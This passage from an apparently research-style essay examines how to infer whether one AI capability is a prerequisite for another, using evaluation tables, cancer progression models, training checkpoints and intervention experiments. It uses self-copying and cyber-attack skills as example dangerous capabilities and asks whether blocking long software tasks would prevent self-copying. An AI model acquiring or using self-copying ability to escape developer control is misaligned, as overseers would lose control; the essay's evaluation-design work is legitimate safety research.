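| Easy inhibits hard | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.125 |

The numbers are yearly rates. In the last row, for example, a model gains the hard capability at a rate of 1 without the easy one, but at only 0.125 with it. More snapshots would not help to choose between the rows, because four rates must be estimated from only three independent shares. A program that fits a mutual hazard network would normally choose the first row, but only because its penalty favours networks with fewer effects.

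Under any set of rates that produces these shares, the easy capability comes first in 53% to 93% of cases. The table therefore gives some information about which capability tends to come first, but it can't show whether the easy one helps, hinders or has no effect on the hard one.

*An Algebraic Approach to Evolutionary Accumulation Models* studies this problem more generally. Its method, HyperALG, writes the relationship between the values and the table as a system of equations and looks for every solution, while most programs search for one set of values that fits the data well. HyperALG treats the observed shares as exact, so any remaining uncertainty doesn't come from a small sample.

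The paper's main example has three features and eight samples. Two samples have only feature 3, one has only feature 1, and five have both. No sample has feature 2, so any probability from 0 to 1 that a subject with only feature 2 will gain feature 1 next fits the data equally well. Yet HyperLAU estimated this probability as 0.6, HyperTraPS as 0.999 and HyperHMM as 0.5. A user who ran only one of these programs could wrongly think the data supported its estimate over other values.

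The programs can also disagree about steps that start from profiles in the data. When the researchers analysed four chromosomal changes in the ovarian tumours, HyperLAU and HyperHMM fitted the data equally well. But for a tumour with only the change on chromosome 4, HyperLAU gave a probability of 0.50 that the next change would be the one on chromosome 8, while HyperHMM gave 0.24. The paper also finds that different histories can be consistent with the same probabilities for future steps.

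This matters for prerequisites because the claim that R requires S is about models with R but not S, and the example table has no such models. The researcher should run several programs, or one program from several starting points, and ignore any estimate that differs between runs that fit the data equally well.

In cancer, a fitted graph of prerequisites is only loosely related to the underlying biology, which biologists describe with a fitness landscape. The landscape assigns each combination of mutations a height according to how well cells with that combination reproduce. Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright introduced the idea in the 1930s, according to *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*. A landscape contains all the paths that a tumour can take, but it can lead to more than one graph, and the same graph can correspond to more than one landscape.

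*Cancer progression models and fitness landscapes* (Diaz-Uriarte, 2017) tested this with 500 simulated landscapes and found a many-to-many relationship between landscapes and graphs. The same landscape could lead to very different graphs, depending partly on the mutation rate and on when the tumours were detected. Many landscapes also had no correct graph. This happens, for instance, when each of two mutations harms a cell on its own but the two together help it, so neither is a prerequisite for the other in the ordinary sense. The methods were worse at predicting which combinations of mutations could exist in these landscapes.

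Developers' choices could have a similar effect on AI models, although models don't reproduce like cells. If a developer rewards a model only for completing whole cyber attacks, the model may earn nothing for just finding a flaw or just exploiting one, so it may learn both skills together. Another developer might reward each skill separately. Tables from the two developers could then support different graphs even if the skills depend on each other in the same way.

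### The closest study of language models

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) made the nearest attempt to find dependencies between the capabilities of language models, in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They analysed the scores of more than 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks. They did not use an accumulation model, and working with scores avoids having to choose cut-offs.

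Before looking for dependencies, the researchers grouped the models by base model, because models with a shared ancestor have much in common. Of the families built on eight widely used base models, five had scores that varied in similar ways. The researchers dropped one of the five because the fit was better without it, leaving two families from Meta's Llama series and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series.

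Their method assumes that three hidden capabilities determine the six scores, and that each capability can influence only those after it. It works in three stages:

1. For each base model, find three independent sources of variation in the scores of its descendants.
2. Search for one set of three capabilities that could turn these sources into the observed scores for all four base models. The strength of each influence can differ between base models, but its direction can't.
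3. Choose the arrangement that comes closest to keeping the sources independent.

The comparison between base models is what makes the direction possible to estimate. With only one base model, many arrangements would fit equally well.

The resulting order was general reasoning, then instruction-following, then advanced mathematics. Jin and colleagues suggest that instruction-following helps with mathematics because a model must understand the problem and give its answer in the required format. The estimated effect was about twice as large in the two Qwen families as in the two Llama families.

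They then tested this link by training four base models on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, and measuring the effect on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. One of the four, Google's Gemma-2-9B, was not in the original analysis.

| Base model | Instructions before | Instructions after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
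| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Mathematics scores rose by three to five percentage points in the Qwen models but not in the other two, even though those two improved most at following instructions. Jin and colleagues interpret the results as support for the link, but only the Qwen results support it, and the Qwen models may have become better at formatting answers rather than at mathematics. The researchers could not properly test the step from general reasoning to instruction-following, because training on a reasoning benchmark barely improved the models' scores on that benchmark.

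The order also depended on the choice of models. When the researchers added two smaller base models, the last two capabilities stayed much the same, but the first changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. They suggest that the samples may have been too small, since the new base models had only 65 and 94 descendants, while each of the original four had more than 150.

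The paper's results on mathematics questions give more reason for caution. The method put college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, an order Jin and colleagues call counterintuitive. The method always arranges capabilities in a hierarchy, but they acknowledge that two capabilities could be correlated without either affecting the other.

Even a correct hierarchy of this kind would not show prerequisites. An arrow from instruction-following to mathematics means that improving instruction-following would tend to improve mathematics, but a model might still be able to do mathematics without it. The study does go further than a capability table could, because it compares models that share a base model and checks part of the result by training. It provides moderate evidence that one skill can help another in some models, but no evidence that any of the skills is strictly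 necessary.

### Prediction without prerequisites

An order that comes only from differences in difficulty can still be useful. In the invented example, a third of all snapshots have the hard capability, but only 14% of the snapshots without the easy capability have it. These figures are the same in all three rows of the table of processes, because they depend only on the shares of the profiles. A model's failure on the easy test is therefore a reason to worry less about the hard capability, although the model may still have it.

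Results from language models also suggest that a profile of abilities can predict scores on other tests. Kearns hid one reasoning task at a time and estimated models' abilities from the other 18. He then used those abilities, along with the weaker models' scores on the hidden task, to predict how the strongest fifth of models would score on it. The average squared error was 1.16 on a transformed scale, compared with 3.56 when predicting from size alone, and the ability profile beat size on all 19 tasks. A simpler summary of the scores had an error of 1.47, and the difference between it and the ability profile was not statistically significant. None of these predictions required knowing whether one ability depended on another.

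Related models can help predict a model's missing scores, even though they are poor evidence of a prerequisite. Jin and colleagues hid some of the scores of models descended from Qwen2.5-14B and estimated them from the remaining results. In one test, the typical error was 12.4 percentage points when they used the whole leaderboard and 7.0 when they used only models with the same base. A researcher estimating a missing score for a company's model should therefore give most weight to that company's own models.

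Predicting a whole path is harder than filling a gap in a table. *Every which way?* used simulations to test how well cancer progression models predict tumours' paths. The models did well when the fitness landscape had a single peak and the sample was large, but poorly with samples of the size then common in cancer research. When the landscape had several peaks, they did poorly even with large samples. For a capability table, forecasting that a model will probably gain S before R is more realistic than forecasting its next five capabilities.

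Both kinds of prediction also assume that developers keep training models in roughly the same way. If most models in the table are general-purpose, the order may not apply to a model trained mainly on biology. A developer that deliberately weakens one capability also changes the pattern, which makes prevention much harder than prediction.

If a developer blocks the easy capability in the invented example, hoping to prevent the hard one, the hard one appears at the same rate as in models that lack the easy one. The table shows what share of snapshots would then have the hard capability if testers took the snapshots at the same times as before.

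| Process | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 33% | 33% |
| Easy promotes hard | 33% | 20% |
| Easy inhibits hard | 33% | 50% |

The same data are therefore consistent with a policy having no effect, helping, or making things worse. Only experiments that change one capability and measure the other can show which of these is true.

If models need skill at long software tasks (S) to copy themselves (R), limiting that skill would also prevent self-copying. If the two only tend to arrive together as models improve, a developer could give up a valuable skill and still have a model that can copy itself. The model's low score on the software test would also be misleading, because it would no longer indicate that the model was weak in general. A company that relies on such a restriction should therefore keep testing for self-copying directly.

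## Testing a fitted order before relying on it

A program that fits accumulation models returns an order even when the data in the table are random. The easiest tests of that order reuse the existing table. Stronger tests need results from later models, checkpoints or new training runs.

### Resampling whole lineages

Resampling can also show whether an order depends on a few rows. The researcher draws about 1,000 new tables at random from the old one, as in the comparison between companies, and refits the tree to each. An edge that appears in 950 of the 1,000 trees is stable, while one that appears in 400 could easily have been different. The researcher should report this count for every edge.

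Resampling should also draw lineages rather than rows. Suppose again that the six snapshots with self-copying (R) in the example table come from only two base models, so that the 20 rows represent 16 lineages. R will be missing from fewer than 0.1% of resampled tables if the researcher draws 20 rows, but from 12% if the researcher draws 16 lineages. Tables without R provide no evidence about its parent.

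*Every which way?*, a study of tumour paths by Diaz-Uriarte and Vasallo, shows how unstable real results can be. They drew 100 new samples for each of 22 cancer datasets, which had between 27 and 594 tumours, and compared the predicted paths with the original ones. Larger datasets did not give more stable predictions. One breast cancer dataset had only four events, but two of them occurred in only four tumours each, and repeated runs of the program on the same data produced different requirements. A capability that only a few AI models have could cause the same problem.

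Resampling can't produce a profile that the table lacks. The example table has no snapshot with R but without long software tasks (S), so every resampled table will also fit the claim that R needs S. Resampling can also drop exceptions that the table does contain. When the researcher draws single rows, 36% of the new tables leave out the one snapshot that has laboratory troubleshooting (B) without S.

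### Comparing the tree with simpler explanations

The simplest alternative to a tree is a model in which no capability affects any other. To test it, the researcher shuffles each column of the table separately. This keeps each capability as common as before but breaks any link between capabilities. As calculated earlier, R would still appear only with S in 13% of shuffles of the example table.

A program that tries many edges will find some that look good by chance. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs, and about two would pass a test at the 0.05 level even if all ten capabilities were unrelated. The researcher must therefore repeat the whole search for a tree on each shuffled table, then compare the best tree from the real table with the best trees from the shuffled ones.

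General ability could still explain a fitted order that beats this alternative, so the researcher should also simulate tables in which one shared ability determines all the results. The example table would fail this test, because one shared ability would usually produce the same pattern of S and R.

A different test asks whether accumulation on a tree fits the table at all. Labouriau (2026), in *GraphInfer*, describes a software package that includes one. Its model assumes that each subject follows a single path through the tree and stops somewhere along it. The events on that path are present and all others are absent, but each result has some chance of being recorded wrongly. The test has four steps:

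1. Fit this accumulation model to the table, along with a more flexible model that describes associations between events without assuming an order. Calculate T, the flexible model's advantage on a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.
2. Use the fitted accumulation model to simulate B new tables.
3. Fit both models to each simulated table and calculate the same advantage, T*.
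4. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of simulated tables in which T* is at least T) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means the flexible model's advantage is larger than it would usually be if the accumulation model were true. In Labouriau's worked example, the data covered 500 subjects and came from a known tree with 12 events, and 2% of the entries were wrong. The flexible model had at least as large an advantage in 11 of 99 simulated tables, giving a p-value of 0.12, so the test correctly did not reject the tree. A simpler version that assumes error-free data gave 0.01 and wrongly rejected it.

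The test is less reliable when the table has few subjects relative to the number of events. With 57 events and 21 subjects, it rejected 7 of 20 datasets that came from trees, when a test at the 5% level should reject about one. The same problem could occur with a table of 30 AI systems and dozens of columns.

Passing the test is weak evidence for an order. If each event has its own error rate, the accumulation model can reproduce a table of unrelated events by treating every event as an error, so a high estimated error rate is a warning sign. Labouriau's model also makes events on different branches mutually exclusive, which an oncogenetic tree does not. The tree fitted to the example table puts B and R on separate branches, but four snapshots have both. A researcher with a capability table should therefore keep the four steps but simulate the tables from an oncogenetic tree.

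### Predicting models that came later

A harder test is to fit the tree model only to snapshots released before a cutoff date, fix its predictions, and then see which capabilities later AI models gain. The predictions have to beat the simple rule that an AI model will next gain the most common capability it lacks.

The rule of predicting the most common missing capability is hard to beat because it never contradicts a tree that fits the table exactly. In such a table, a parent is at least as common as its child, so the rule picks a missing parent before its child. The tree and the rule can therefore disagree only about which capability comes next among those whose parents are already present.

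In the example table, both predict S for a snapshot with no capabilities and B for one with only S. Because their predictions never differ, even perfect predictions would be no evidence for the tree.

A larger table could show whether the tree predicts better than the simple rule. Suppose half of all snapshots have capability Y, which has no prerequisite, 30% have P, and 27% have Q, which requires P. For a snapshot with P but neither Y nor Q, the simple rule predicts Y because it is more common. The tree favours Q because 90% of the snapshots with P also have Q. The researcher should count only cases where the two predictions differ, use one per lineage, and leave out releases that gain both capabilities at once. If the two methods were equally good, the tree would beat the rule in five out of five cases about 3% of the time, so five is the smallest number of cases that could give a convincing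 result.

### Results when the true order was known

Nobody knows the true order for real tumours, so cancer researchers test these methods on simulated ones. Diaz-Uriarte's 2015 study covered 864 combinations of conditions, with 20 datasets for each, and oncogenetic trees did best overall. The true orders involved 7, 9 or 11 mutations. Under some conditions, 100 tumours were enough to recover the order perfectly. But with the same kind of tumour growth and the same sample size, a poor choice of method or sampling could mean that 70% to 90% of the inferred relations were false, or that 70% to 90% of the true ones were missed.

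He also tested the methods for cases where researchers don't know which mutations matter, by adding four irrelevant mutations for every relevant one. Keeping only the common mutations usually discarded some relevant ones, so the methods missed more of the true order. He concluded that identifying the relevant mutations might be a better use of resources than increasing the sample from 100 tumours to 1,000. For AI, this is a reason to choose a few columns carefully instead of adding every available benchmark.

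The best time to take samples depended on how the tumours grew. In one growth model, nearly all tumours sampled at the end had five or six mutations, so the intermediate stages were missing, and sampling at different stages worked better. A table of only the newest AI models would have the same gap. Adding some artificial samples with no mutations also generally improved the results of oncogenetic trees. An AI researcher could justify adding a few such rows, because an untrained network lacks every capability.

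Diaz-Uriarte and Vasallo tested how well the methods predict whole paths. They simulated 20,000 tumours on each of 1,260 fitness landscapes with 7 or 10 genes, then drew 56,700 datasets of 50, 200 or 4,000 tumours from the simulations. On the most rugged landscapes, the methods missed about half of the paths that tumours took, and more than 75% of the paths they predicted never occurred. The methods assume that a new mutation never blocks another, but mutations often blocked others on those landscapes.

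A doctor, or a company that wants to know what its next model might do, may need to predict only the next step. Diaz-Colunga, Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional prediction of consecutive tumor evolution using cancer progression models*, used the same simulated datasets to test how well 13 variants of five methods did this. Predictions closely matched the truth only for certain combinations of landscape and current profile, and features of the current profile could matter much more than features of the whole landscape. For 25 real cancer datasets, they lacked the information needed to make a principled choice between the methods. An AI researcher should therefore report accuracy separately for each starting profile, since a good average could hide poor predictions for the models that matter most.

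### Following models through training

Developers can observe the order directly by saving checkpoints throughout a training run and testing each one. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, did this with small models trained on eight tasks, such as sorting and addition, at three levels of difficulty. Six model sizes gave 144 combinations of task, level and size. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row, and 142 of the 144 cases met this threshold. The table gives the training step at which models learned four of the tasks, with addition at two levels.

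| Task | 0.4 million parameters | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | 25 million | 85 million | 151 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort eight numbers | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| Add one-digit numbers | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |
| Add three-digit numbers | 7,500 | 10,500 | 6,900 | 11,500 | 7,900 | 13,000 |
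| Hardest remainder problems | 16,000 | 9,100 | 8,100 | 6,200 | 6,000 | 5,800 |

Parts of the order changed with model size. The smallest model learned to sort eight numbers before it learned to add one-digit numbers, while the four largest learned them in the opposite order. Other parts changed from run to run, so one training run is not enough to establish an order. In the table, the smallest model learned three-digit addition long before the remainder problems, but in another run it learned the remainder problems first, after 16,000 steps, and the addition after 19,500.

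The 50% pass mark also affected some results. Five of the six models learned to compare two-digit numbers, supposedly the harder task, before one-digit numbers, and the sixth learned both at the same checkpoint. This probably has little to do with skill, because a model that always answers "less" scores about 49% on random two-digit pairs, just under the pass mark, but only 45% on one-digit pairs, which are equal more often.

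Researchers could also use checkpoints to test accumulation models. They could train many small models, take one random checkpoint from each, hide the training step, fit a tree and compare it with the recorded order. With models like Billa's, the tree would probably correctly put sorting eight numbers before multiplying one-digit by two-digit numbers. But it could also make sorting look like a prerequisite, because every model learned it at least 1,800 steps earlier. Multiplication doesn't seem to require sorting, and even a complete record of training can't show whether it does.

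Researchers can also build a known dependency into the training data. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, trained models on artificial languages in which otherwise identical facts rested on shallow or deeper statistical evidence. Early in training, the models took more than four times as long to learn the facts that rested on deeper evidence. Picozzi assigned the facts at random, so the delay can't come from some facts being harder to begin with. An accumulation model that could not recover a known order like this one would not deserve trust on dangerous capabilities.

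Small models are much better for testing the method than for predicting the order in leading models. Billa found that one measure of how models represent their input changed in nearly the same way during training in two language models, one 17.5 times the size of the other. But that measure did not predict which of several hard tasks a model would learn first. A model with 2.8 billion parameters reached 50% on a logical deduction task at the end of training. One with 410 million never learned the task. It peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Many dangerous capabilities probably appear only in models far larger than either, and often only after further training. To learn the order of those capabilities, companies would have to test checkpoints of their own leading models.

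### Changing one capability and retesting

The most direct way to test a supposed prerequisite is to add or remove it and see what happens to the other capability. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding simpler skills. They trained one group of small language models only on artificial problems that require combining two facts. They trained another group on these problems and on the simpler skill of finding facts in a text or recalling them from training. The second group became better at the combined problems, although both groups received the same total number of examples. Sun and colleagues repeated each condition five times and describe the result as evidence of prerequisites. The result shows that the simpler skills help, but the combined skill might still be possible without them.

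To find out whether R needs S, a developer would have to remove S, for example by leaving most computer code out of the training data, and then try hard to teach the model R. A single confirmed success would show that S is not a prerequisite. Failures would be weaker evidence, because even if ten attempts all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The developer would also need a comparison model that is equally weak in general but still has S, in case removing S made the model worse at everything. Because teaching a model to copy itself is risky, researchers should start with a harmless substitute, such as installing an ordinary program on a rented server.

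Experiments of this kind need several runs. Billa froze one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 training steps. Freezing the layer nearest the output delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the other layer brought it forward by 8,000. In a repeat with a different random starting point, freezing either layer delayed it.

Before such an experiment, the researcher should work out what each candidate model predicts. In June 2026, Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues set out how to do this for all the main accumulation models. They use Judea Pearl's notation, in which P(A | C = 0) is the probability of A among subjects that happen to lack C, and P(A | do(C = 0)) is the probability of A if someone prevents C.

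The example is a tree in which A has a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3. C and D can each occur only after A, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. The next table shows the difference between preventing C and removing tumours with C from the data.

| Share of tumours | Nothing changed | C prevented | Tumours with C deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| With only A | 8% | 28% | 13% |
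| With only B | 15% | 15% | 23% |

Preventing C stops some tumours with A from going further, but it doesn't change how many gain A. Deleting the tumours with C from the data is the same mistake as deleting snapshots from the example table, because it wrongly suggests that fewer tumours would gain A.

The same reasoning gives clear predictions for the example table:

| Model | R if developers block S | R if developers block B |
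|---|---|---|
| Fitted tree, where B and R each need S | Disappears | Unchanged |
| Chain from S to B to R | Disappears | Disappears |
| No dependencies | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Two experiments, one that blocks S and one that blocks B, could therefore tell all three models apart.

Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues also distinguish between killing every cell that has a mutation and making the mutation harmless. Discarding every version of a model that shows a capability resembles killing the cells, while removing the capability's effects and continuing to train the same model resembles making the mutation harmless. A tree can't represent this difference, so its prediction may hold under one policy but not the other.

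The framework assumes that an intervention changes only its target and no other probabilities. This is doubtful for AI, because removing code from the training data may weaken many skills besides programming. The framework also takes the fitted model as given, so only the experiment can show whether the predicted effect of an intervention is correct. A model with some wrong dependencies may still be useful if it correctly ranks the capabilities by which to block first, and Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues propose judging models by that ranking.

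### What evaluations would have to provide

Most of these checks need more than a list of which models passed which tests. A set of evaluations designed for this purpose would include the following:

- **One set of tests.** Testers run every test on every snapshot, with separate tasks for each capability so that passing one does not require passing another. They add tests of unrelated skills, which let researchers compare models of similar general ability.
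- **Fixed elicitation.** Every snapshot gets the same tools, token limit, number of attempts and amount of expert time. Testers set the cut-offs in advance. They then retest a random tenth of the snapshots with much more effort, to estimate how often the main tests miss a capability.
- **Weak as well as strong models.** The table includes old models, small ones, and ones that specialise in biology or programming, because these are the most likely to break the usual order. The earlier example of an easy and a hard capability needed 62 unrelated snapshots to make even one exception very likely.
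- **Recorded ancestry.** Each row names the base model and any teacher models, and says whether the developer filtered the training data or removed a capability later.
- **Checkpoints.** For at least a few lineages, developers provide several versions from the same training run, including some from before the capabilities appeared. Repeated runs of smaller models show how much of the order is due to chance.
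- **Published failures.** Testers publish every result, including failed attempts, and say whether the model refused, ran out of tokens, had a problem with its tools or tried and got it wrong. Blank cells mean only that nobody ran the test.

Companies may object that publishing such results would help people misuse their models. To reduce that risk, testers could publish a table of passes and failures without the test questions or the models' answers. They could also replace the names of unreleased models with codes, as long as they still showed which models were related.
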